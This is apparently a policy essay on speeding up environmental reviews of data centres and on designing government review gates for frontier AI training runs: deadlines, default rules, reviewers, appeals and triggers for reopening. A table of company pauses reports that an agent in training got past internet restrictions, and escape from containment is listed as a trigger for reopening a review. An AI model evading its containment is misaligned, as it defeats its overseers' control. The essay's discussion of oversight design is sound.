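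A programmatic assessment can delay the first developers who wait for it. By Zapatka and Landau's medians, building on one cuts the time for a full statement from 1,087 days to 593, a saving of 494 days. Suppose the programmatic assessment takes 1,000 days. A developer who applies the day it starts and waits for it would finish after 1,593 days, compared with 1,087 for an ordinary study. Waiting saves time only for developers who apply more than about 506 days after the assessment starts.

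New York's pause on permits makes developers wait for what the law firm Pillsbury calls a generic environmental impact statement. The study will probably speed up later projects, but the 30 that already had applications pending may be delayed by up to a year. The state could have let those 30 continue with their own studies.

A general study also can't describe a particular aquifer or the distance to the nearest home. If officials forget this, they will repeat the mistake made at Townsite, where officials relied on a study of something different. The SPEED Act would also let federal agencies rely on reviews done under state or other federal laws if these meet NEPA's requirements. That would end some pointless duplication, as long as someone checks that the earlier review covered the same issues.

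### California's bargain

California's SB 887, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 21 September 2026, makes reviews harder to avoid but speeds up litigation for some developers. State senator Steve Padilla introduced it after Sebastian Rucci tried to build a data centre in Imperial County without a review. A similar approach had worked in Gilroy, where Amazon was able to start building a $2 billion data centre with little public input after years of negotiation with city staff, according to KPBS's *New California law requires environmental analysis before data centers can be built*.

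The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 887* (2026), applies CEQA to "the issuance of entitlements related to the development and operation of a data center". According to Mondaq's *California's Governor Signs Nation's "Most Comprehensive" Data Center Laws* (2026), this ends approval without review even where local zoning allows data centres. Agencies also can't use CEQA's categorical exemptions for private data centres, apart from utilities' own facilities and some university research facilities. Before the bill passed, the law firm Manatt doubted in *SB 887 Would Curb CEQA Exemptions for Data Centers* that this would change much, because large data centres were probably not using those exemptions. Ending approval without review, the route Rucci tried to use, probably matters more.

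Every new private data centre will now need at least an initial study. If the study finds no significant harm, or the developer changes the project to avoid it, the agency can finish with a short declaration. Otherwise it must prepare a full report. The definition of a data centre has no minimum size, so small ones need a study too. Neighbouring buildings under common control count as one facility, which makes it harder to avoid the rules by splitting a campus. SB 887 doesn't define "entitlements", so a developer could still argue, for example, that a grading permit isn't one.

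In return, a developer can apply for certification as an "environmental leadership" project. California created this programme in 2011 and later extended it to clean energy, transport and water projects, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. The local agency must first certify that the data centre meets eleven conditions. Nine of them require the developer to:

- pay in advance the full cost of connecting to the grid
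- commit to paying for all the grid investment that serves the site, including new power stations, with a fee if the data centre closes early
- avoid increasing fossil fuel use in California
- include zero-carbon storage that can meet the site's peak demand for at least four hours
- use storage on the site to help the grid when supply is tight
- rely on its own zero-carbon generation as far as feasible
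- run entirely on zero-carbon electricity, hour by hour, within five years of opening, with 75 per cent of it from newly developed sources
- use recycled water and water-efficient technology, or cooling that needs no water
- sign at least one binding agreement that benefits nearby communities

The other two conditions apply requirements from existing state laws. The developer must also address its greenhouse gas emissions in a set order. It must first reduce them directly at the site if it can, in ways that also clean the local air, and then elsewhere in the same air district. It may buy offsets only for the remaining emissions, and must look for local offsets first.

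If the governor then certifies the project, the courts aim to resolve any CEQA lawsuit in about 270 days. Ordinary CEQA lawsuits can take several years, according to Manatt. The agency also has to assemble the record for the court during the review, so that it is ready when a suit begins. The governor can certify projects until 1 January 2032.

### Is the faster route worth it?

Rucci's planned data centre would draw 330 megawatts. To qualify, it would need four hours of storage at that load, or 1,320 megawatt-hours. At an assumed price of $200 per kilowatt-hour, the storage would cost about $264 million.

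Suppose opponents sue 30 per cent of the time, work stops during the suit, and an ordinary suit takes three years. Certification would shorten the suit to 270 days, or 0.74 years, for an expected saving of 0.3 × (3 − 0.74) = 0.68 years. If each year of delay costs $10 million, the saving is worth about $7 million, which is less than the batteries would cost. If the developer has already ordered $5 billion of chips that lose $1 billion of value each year, the saving is worth about $680 million.

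The bargain could therefore attract a large technology company, but probably not a developer that has a site but no customer yet. The comparison leaves out the cost of the other conditions and any income from selling stored power to the grid.

The hourly electricity condition looks hardest to meet. Four hours of batteries won't keep a solar-powered data centre running overnight, so the developer would need much more storage or a source that runs around the clock, such as a geothermal plant, which SB 887 also lets the governor certify for the faster route. At a hearing, Khara Boender of the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, called the requirements "virtually impossible". She represents companies that would like weaker requirements, but if she is right, the law will add reviews without making anything faster.

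Nobody can judge this yet, because the law doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027 and a state office still has to write uniform standards for the conditions. Until those standards are written, developers can't be sure what "to the maximum extent feasible" means for their power supply.

The faster route also does not shorten the study, only the litigation, which affects a minority of projects. California could have offered more, such as a deadline for the review or fewer questions for data centres that meet the standards. For example, a data centre that uses no water for cooling hardly needs a long analysis of the aquifer.

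Six other laws that Newsom signed on the same day may help in this way. KALW's *Governor Newsom signs bundle of data center regulations* (2026) reports that three cover who pays for the electricity grid, and one requires developers to provide figures on water demand and supply as a condition of local approval. With a general rule on grid costs, fewer residents need to argue about their electricity bills in a review that can't set electricity prices.

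### Faster routes in Britain and Europe

The United Kingdom has created a faster route without conditions like California's. Since January 2026, developers in England have been able to ask ministers to treat a data centre as nationally significant infrastructure, the category for major roads and power stations. Ministers then decide the application instead of the local council. The law normally gives inspectors six months to examine the application and three more to make a recommendation. Ministers then have three months to decide.

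These limits apply only after the developer has consulted the public and prepared its documents, including any environmental assessment. *Data centres* (Tucker, 2026), a guide by the law firm Burges Salmon, adds that the government was still preparing the national policy statement that will define which data centres qualify. Until that exists, developers have to choose between the national and local routes without knowing the criteria. The government also plans further changes to the national route through 2027. The uncertainty is real, although Tucker's firm sells advice on this choice.

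The national route also doesn't remove opposition or the need to assess effects properly. In February 2026 a proposal for a "green data centre" in Edinburgh failed to get planning permission although officials had recommended approval. Scotland has its own planning system, so the case doesn't test the English route, but it suggests that councillors will look closely at environmental claims even when officials support a project.

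Under the European Union's plan for "strategic projects", a data centre could qualify for easier treatment because of its importance, which is closer to the British model than to California's. In California, qualifying depends on what the developer will do about electricity, water and emissions. An importance test is quicker to apply, but it gives the developer no reason to change the design.

### Promises with monitoring

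An authority can also save time by securing mitigation early. If a developer accepts an enforceable limit that keeps an effect from being significant, a shorter study may be enough. Both CEQA and the English screening rules allow this.

The commitment has to be in place when the authority relies on it. At Iver, the government had expected to secure the measures later, when it approved details that the first permission left open. Tucker explains that a 2025 court ruling, *CG Fry*, led the government to accept that it could no longer rely on securing them at that stage. The charity Global Action Plan says it will use the eventual agreement at Iver as a precedent with other developers. It also wants ministers to require every developer to show that its data centre won't raise total UK emissions or worsen local water shortages.

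Monitoring could replace some of the prediction. Nobody knows exactly how loud a data centre's fans will be after two changes of equipment. If the permission caps noise at the nearest house and requires the operator to publish readings, the forecast matters less. The authority could approve the first building, check the readings, and allow the second only if the first has stayed within the limit. This would suit a campus that the developer already plans to build in stages.

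Such limits fail if nobody enforces them. A condition that, after repeated breaches, automatically reduces the power a site may draw would worry an operator much more than the small fine that xAI expected in Mississippi. Even when mitigation is binding, a developer can promise quieter fans at a bad site, and a short study may never compare that site with a better one.

### AI tools for writing studies

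Federal agencies are trying to write studies faster with AI. *Workshop Summary Report on Using AI Tools* (Nally, Parker and colleagues, 2025) describes several projects. The Department of Energy's PermitAI programme has collected more than 80,000 NEPA documents, and agencies were testing a search tool and a chatbot that draw on them. Idaho National Laboratory uses another tool to write project descriptions for categorical exclusions, and the engineering firm Jacobs uses AI with human checks to sort public comments.

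These tools can save staff a lot of routine work, but they can't make a wildlife survey finish before the breeding season or shorten a comment period. If a study takes 24 months and drafting accounts for six of them, halving the drafting time saves three months. Nobody seems to have measured the saving for a full impact statement. Models have improved greatly since the workshop in April 2025, so the tools may now do more than participants described. Participants' other concerns, such as incompatible databases and the need for people to check the output, depend less on model quality.

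Saren warns that courts may reject a study if the agency can't show how it reached its conclusions. A judge has to decide whether officials took a serious look at the effects, which is difficult if an AI model produced the analysis and nobody can trace its reasoning. An invented fact in the draft would also help opponents challenge the study. And because extra text takes almost no effort to produce, officials who fear a lawsuit may pad their studies even more.

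A stronger reason to want these tools is that they could make adequate studies cheap, which would give officials less reason to skip them. Saren cites research showing that more than half of the NEPA lawsuits against the US Forest Service alleged that the agency had wrongly omitted a study. In December 2025, the House unanimously passed the ePermit Act, a first step that would move environmental reviews onto shared digital platforms.

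### Do shortcuts lead to lawsuits and bans?

Critics of faster approvals argue that a developer who avoids a study will lose the saved time in court or provoke a local ban. Iver, Townsite and Imperial County all support the point about courts.

People who want less review reply that those shortcuts failed because the rules were vague. Instead, rebuilding.tech proposes numerical tests. For example, an agency could create a categorical exclusion if more than about 70 per cent of similar projects had ended in a finding of no significant impact. Officials could then look up the answer rather than judge whether a data centre was like a solar farm, as officials in Nevada had to.

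As the reply says, clear exemptions prevent lawsuits, because opponents can't win a case about a missing study if the law plainly requires none. But the 70 per cent test would exempt a class of projects even if nearly three in ten had significant effects. Many of the others may have been harmless only because the study led officials to order mitigation. rebuilding.tech would have agencies document standard mitigation and look out for unusual sites, which would catch some of the harmful projects. A higher threshold would catch more. An exclusion for, say, a 5-megawatt data centre on an existing industrial estate, with fixed limits on noise and generator hours, could be clear and safe.

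Clear exemptions do less to prevent bans, because a town that can't demand a study may still control zoning. Texas has no general equivalent of NEPA but still halted permits for data centres. Strong review laws don't prevent bans either, as New York has a demanding review law and a pause on permits. In California, Richmond had recently adopted a temporary moratorium and Oakland was considering one when Newsom signed SB 887. Sam Uden of the environmental group Net Zero California says in KPBS's *State senator says new data center laws will protect consumers* (2026) that "we don't need moratoriums" if the state's protections are strong. SB 887's first few years will be a good test of that claim.

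The best evidence that a shortcut can provoke a ban comes from Imperial County, where supervisors imposed a moratorium after a public backlash against their handling of Rucci's project. This is only one county, and nobody seems to have compared how often bans follow quick and slow approvals. The neighbours' objections probably matter as much as the procedure. If they fear higher bills and noise, an exemption with firm limits on both gives them protection that an exemption alone doesn't.

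The table sets out what each device could save and what it puts at risk.

| Device | Delay it removes | Purpose it may sacrifice |
|---|---|---|
| Deadlines and page limits | Months when a study sits idle; some padding | Surveys and research that need longer than the deadline |
| Narrower scope and deference | Analysis of separate projects; some repeat studies | Knowledge of distant power plants and combined effects |
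| Short filing periods and comment rules | Late suits that worry lenders | Claims by people who learn the facts too late |
| Deadlines for courts | Much of the time a suit takes | Careful judgment in complicated cases |
| Approval stays in force during repairs | Halts to construction | A study early enough to change the project |
| Programmatic assessment | Repeated analysis of common effects | Local detail; time for projects that must wait for the first study |
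| Fixed standards for a faster route | In California, long lawsuits | Scrutiny of harms that the standards leave out |
| Binding mitigation with monitoring | Long studies of effects that the developer must prevent; suits over empty promises | Comparison with other sites and designs |
| AI-assisted drafting | Writing, searching and sorting comments | Reasoning that officials understand and can defend |

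## Timing and review rules for a training-run assessment

Epoch AI's capability index combines the results of many tests into one score for each model. Between February 2024 and June 2026, the lead on the index changed hands at a median interval of about seven weeks. If a training run had to wait the two years that NEPA allows for a full impact statement, the lead would change about fifteen times at that rate before the run started, and the statement's baseline would describe models that hardly anyone still used.

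A very short review has the opposite problem, because officials may only have time to check that the developer has filled in every section. But there is more time for review than the seven-week figure implies, because a developer has to reserve chips well before a large run. If it files its assessment two months before the planned start, even a 60-day review will cause no delay, just as a data centre's assessment may cause none while the developer waits for a grid connection. The review would delay only a developer that changed its plans late.

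### What happens if the deadline passes

A review deadline has little effect unless the law specifies what happens when the reviewer misses it. American rules on this vary by regulator. A company that wants to test a new drug on people files its plan with the Food and Drug Administration and may start 30 days later unless the agency objects. A company that wants to make a new chemical notifies the EPA, which has 90 days to review it. Until 2016, the company could go ahead if the EPA had not acted by the deadline. Congress changed the rule that year, and the company must now wait for a finding on the chemical's risks even when the agency is late, as it often is. Nobody may build a nuclear power plant without permission from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, however long the commission takes.

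To compare the defaults, suppose developers propose 1,000 training runs, of which 100 are dangerous. (There are far fewer real frontier runs.) The reviewer finishes 70 per cent of its reviews on time. When it finishes a review, it stops 80 per cent of the dangerous runs and mistakenly stops 10 per cent of the safe ones.

| If the review is late | Dangerous runs that go ahead | Safe runs stopped by mistake | Safe runs held past the deadline |
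|---|---|---|---|
| The run may proceed | 44 | 63 | 0 |
| The run must wait | 20 | 90 | 270 |

The default affects only the 300 runs whose reviews are late. If the reviewer finished everything on time, 20 dangerous runs would go ahead and 90 safe ones would be stopped under either rule. Hiring enough reviewers may therefore matter more than choosing the right default. The example also assumes that dangerous runs take no longer to review than safe ones. They probably take longer, in which case more than 44 dangerous runs would go ahead under the first rule.

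The drug rule is tolerable because an early trial usually involves few people and the agency can halt it later, whereas nobody can undo a reactor accident or the release of a chemical into a river. A pretraining run starts out more like the drug trial. In the example run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the new model doesn't reach the amount of computation used to train its predecessor until day 10 of 100, so it can do little new harm before then.

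Different defaults would make sense at different stages. Pretraining could start 30 days after the developer files, unless the reviewer objects. At the later test points, the run would stop until the reviewer had seen the results. Reinforcement learning starts from a model that may already be dangerous, so it would need clearance before it begins.

Stopping a run is expensive. If the 145,000 chips in the example cost $35,000 each and last five years, they lose about $2.8 million of value a day, so a five-day stop would cost about $14 million unless the developer had other work for them. This cost is a good reason to limit the review at a test point to days and to have the testers ready beforehand.

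The proposals in Washington mostly concern the release of models. OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law in June 2026, and *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), written for the Institute for Security + Technology, examines it clause by clause. The blueprint would require the government to evaluate the most capable models before release, but the evaluators couldn't block a release, and if they missed the deadline, the developer could release its model without penalty. The American AI Security Act, introduced in November, would give the National Security Agency 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30-day extension. Release would generally depend on the developer carrying out the agency's recommendations, but it could also go ahead if the government ran out of time, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Senator Adam Schiff's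 MONITOR Act would require approval before any release, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024) applies the stricter default to training. Developers would at first notify the government of a planned run, later submit a risk assessment, and eventually need a regulator's approval, as they would for a rocket launch. If the regulator couldn't be sure that the risk was low enough, the run would not happen. Belfield argues that this would add little burden because companies already assess the risks of such expensive projects. That may be true of the paperwork, but the argument leaves out the delay while developers wait for a decision.

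### Government holds on releases

The United States already has something like a gate for releases, though the government says it is voluntary. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, directed agencies to design a framework under which developers would give the government up to 30 days' access to a new model before sharing it with other trusted partners. A draft in May had allowed 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing.

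Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. AFP's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026) reports that Anthropic couldn't reliably separate out those users, so it shut off access for everyone. The department withdrew the controls on 30 June, ending what Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) calls an 18-day standoff. By then Anthropic had added more safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*.

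OpenAI had planned a public launch of GPT-5.6 for 26 June, but at the government's request it gave the model only to a small group of partners that day. It released the model publicly about two weeks later (AFP, *OpenAI to launch new model after US freeze*, 2026).

ARI claims that the administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". The evidence for "unspecified criteria" is good. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the White House finalised its framework in August and had still not published it on 10 September. The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026) cites an Axios report that the framework is classified and exempts open-source models. "Regularly preventing" is stronger than the public record supports, since that record contains one legal order, which withdrew models already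 on sale, and one request, which a company obeyed.

The White House denies that it approves releases. According to Reporter.gr's *Ο Τραμπ παίρνει στα χέρια του την «πύλη» της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, an official told CNBC that cooperation is voluntary and that companies still decide when and how widely to release their models. But CNBC's sources said the administration was choosing which companies could use new models early (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that a request is hardly voluntary when a competitor has just had its models shut down. The think tank opposes the administration, but the timing supports its point, since OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 exactly two weeks after the order against Anthropic.

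These holds were short, and the one on Anthropic may have improved its safeguards. But without published criteria, outsiders can't tell whether the government was responding to a danger or whether the added safeguards fixed it, so they can't tell whether either hold was used as a delay tactic.

### The companies' own pauses

Anthropic and OpenAI also stopped work voluntarily in 2026. *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reports that their leaders cited these decisions when they called for stricter rules on 30 November. OpenAI described its August pauses in *Path to Astra*, and the Press Trust of India reported the terms of the September pause.

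| Pause | What led to it | What stopped | How long | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | The Hugging Face attack and signs of Astra's hacking ability | Reinforcement learning for models nearing deployment; the largest planned run | Two weeks; until 28 August for the largest run | Stronger safeguards, which OpenAI tested on smaller runs |
| OpenAI, September | An agent in training got past internet restrictions | Other training, testing and use with tools, for the most capable models | Apparently over by November | OpenAI's confidence in additional safeguards |
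| Anthropic, November | No particular incident | Pretraining of the next model | About two months, until January | Better alignment and security for the weights |

Anthropic had also paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks in the summer.

A mandatory review of 30 to 60 days would therefore be about as long as delays the companies have already chosen. The comparison is imperfect because a company can time its own pause to suit its plans and end it if a rival pulls ahead. Each company also judged for itself whether it had met its condition for resuming. A law could keep such conditions but have someone else judge whether they are met.

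### Who does the review

Government reviewers can see classified information about weapons and hacking, and the developer doesn't pay them. The obvious candidate to do the reviews is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department unit that tests AI models. A draft House bill implied a budget of about $100 million a year for it. Khan thinks that budget would cover computing power, but that CAISI would struggle to hire scarce experts because AI companies can pay them far more.

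A government reviewer can also lose its independence. In April 2026 the White House asked CAISI's new head, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign days after he started. In June, officials told the unit to stop publishing its assessments, according to the Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. If officials can stop one reviewer from publishing its findings, there is a strong case for a second opinion. But in September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from British government testers, according to a report relayed by Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). It wanted an American review to come first, according to Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026).

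Outside auditors could provide that second opinion, but developers would normally choose and pay them, and few qualified ones exist. The companies that signed the White House's voluntary accord have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. For a compulsory system, ARI suggests that developers pay into a fund the regulator controls, that no auditor earn more than a set share of its revenue from one developer, and that auditors rotate. Under its proposal, government examiners would do all the work at first and share it with outside auditors only once enough good ones existed.

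Khan questions the need for a private auditing industry to cover about five companies. Private assessors are useful when the government has too many cases to handle, and here it has few. That seems right for now, but the number of cases will grow if every internal version of a model needs a check.

A third option is to place government evaluators inside the laboratories, as the SAFE AI Act would. They would test models before both internal use and release. ARI compares a similar team to the Federal Reserve staff who permanently supervise the largest banks. This arrangement suits fast-moving work because the evaluators would already know the containment measures and test results when a developer filed its assessment. They might also come to share the outlook of the people they work beside, so rotating staff matters here too. Schiff (2026) argues in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot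 Afford to Sit on its Hands* that only legislation can require every company to accept independent monitors.

Hashim, who considers the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the current bills, objects to its timetable. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect after 18 months. During that wait, the lead on Epoch's index would change about eleven times.

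### Who may appeal

A developer needs a quick way to challenge an order to stop training. Under ARI's proposal, senior officials could halt training at once in an emergency, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The order would then stay in force during an expedited review, but would lapse if the court took too long. To uphold it, the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. That would be hard to show before a model has caused any harm, although ARI would also require developers to set out in advance the conditions under which they would stop.

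Deciding who may appeal when the reviewer lets a run go ahead is harder. If any opponent could stop a run by suing, a rival could fund a lawsuit, and an ordinary 18-month case would outlast the run by more than a year. Federal courts would probably turn away most members of the public for lack of standing, as in the collider case.

An early House draft had a reasonable compromise. According to *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, if a private verifier found a model too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block its release. If the same rule applied to training, opponents would have to persuade a public official, who would need a technical finding. Under ARI's plan, a whistleblower's report could prompt an extra examination, so an employee with evidence wouldn't need to sue.

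### Keeping secrets without hiding the rules

An assessment of a training run would contain trade secrets and perhaps details of the model's weak points, and developers have good reasons to withhold some of this. OpenAI's blueprint would let them redact reports to protect security, trade secrets and proprietary information, but Khan points out that these categories could cover almost anything. She proposes that developers file the full version confidentially with a regulator and that someone other than the developer settle disputes about redactions.

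ARI proposes something similar for its quarterly reports on how far AI has automated a company's own research. The reports would be confidential, with public summaries only of the part on safety, testing and oversight. The government would publish combined figures for the industry. These would protect individual companies fairly well, though with so few developers, a rival might still work out whose figures had changed.

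The criteria for stopping a run are much less sensitive than the details of the run. An agency could publish the test score at which a run must stop without publishing the test questions or a developer's results. The administration's framework appears to keep both the criteria and the results secret. At Diablo Canyon, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept parts of its study secret, but opponents knew which law the study had to satisfy and could ask a court to check whether it did.

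### One assessment for a series of runs

One pretrained model can lead to many versions, and a full review of each would overwhelm reviewers. Suppose five developers each make ten significant changes a year, and a full review occupies one team for 30 days. The reviews would take 1,500 team-days a year, or about four teams working every day of the year. If each developer instead had one full review a year and nine five-day updates to it, the total would be 375 team-days, or about one team.

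The full review would set limits for the series, much as a programmatic assessment does for a class of building projects. The review might cover runs of up to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in the same isolated training environment, as long as no version scored above a fixed level on hacking or biology tests. A run within those limits would need only an update.

OpenAI's blueprint and several bills also recognise the need for a threshold at which a new version must be reviewed again, but they leave the details for later. The American AI Security Act refers to "substantial modifications". The FRONTIER Act, another House bill, leaves the definition of a similar term to a new office, according to the forum post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. A vague threshold would make it easier for a developer to call a large change small, as Imperial County did with its lot merger. A threshold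 based on computation, test scores and access to outside systems would be easier to check.

### What reopens an assessment

An assessment may become outdated halfway through a training run, but letting anyone reopen it at any time could mean it never ends. A short list of triggers for reopening would help with both problems. The list might include a test score above the forecast, an escape from containment, an attempted theft of the weights, or a decision to make the run larger or connect it to the internet. Each reopening would cover only the new fact and have its own deadline.

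The reporting deadline also matters. If an incident happens on day 20 of the example run and the developer has 15 days to report it, as under the AI Kill Switch Act, the run may have used 75 per cent more computation before officials hear of it. With a 72-hour deadline, the figure is 15 per cent. The forum post *Congress moves at tech pace* says the FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, sets the 72-hour limit, and that three of its four triggers require no actual harm.

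The Kill Switch Act also shows how a definition can miss the most relevant case. It covers incidents outside structured testing, in systems that companies offer to others. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face breach, which preceded the bill by days, began inside a test of an unreleased model, so the bill might not have applied to it.

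Officials need a rule for whether the run continues while they consider the new fact. Whenever somebody disputes that a safeguard is adequate, ARI would halt development until the dispute is over. Applied strictly, this would give anyone who can raise a formal dispute the power to stop a run. A narrower rule could stop the run automatically for an escape or a dangerous test score and let it continue for a few days after a minor change of plan.

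### Could rivals or officials exploit the gate?

The worry that a moratorium would help China applies to reviews too. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models on independent tests, according to Reporter.gr. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, called this worrying and warned that too much bureaucracy could make America lose its lead. A review that exempts open-source models, as the administration's reportedly does, would also not cover a Chinese model that anyone can download.

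A review helps rivals more if its delays accumulate from one model to the next. If every American model came out 30 days late but work on the next one continued during the review, the American lead would shrink by 30 days in total. If the developer had to wait for clearance before using each model to build the next, the delay would reach 150 days after five models. The Blaze reports that the administration's framework restricts company employees' use of a new model during the 30-day review, which could cause delays to accumulate in this way. Such restrictions may still be worthwhile, since a dangerous model can do harm inside the company, but they set the developer back much more than a delay to release alone.

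An official could also use the gate against a political enemy. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration secretly giving the Republican National Committee a new model before an election while withholding it from the Democrats. The think tank accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But the Defense Department was already in a legal fight with Anthropic when the Commerce Department imposed its controls, so suspicion of a political motive isn't far-fetched. The think tank wants Congress to require disclosure and judicial review of any restriction, and perhaps to give itself the power to override one.

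A default that makes developers wait is especially open to this abuse, because a hostile official can block a run by doing nothing. If the run may proceed unless someone objects, the official has to issue an order to stop it, which a court can examine. But under this second default, as Khan says of OpenAI's blueprint, the requirement binds least when the evaluator is most overloaded. An administration that wanted no oversight could let every model pass by cutting the evaluator's budget.

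Khan suggests a limited extension, instead of automatic permission, when the reviewer misses a deadline. In the earlier example, if an extra 30 days let the reviewer finish 90 per cent of its reviews instead of 70, the number of dangerous runs that went ahead would fall from 44 to 28. The other 10 per cent of reviews would still end without a decision. A government might accept that for pretraining, where the danger comes later. For a model that had already shown it could break into other companies' systems, it would be safer to make the developer wait and let it ask a court to order a decision.
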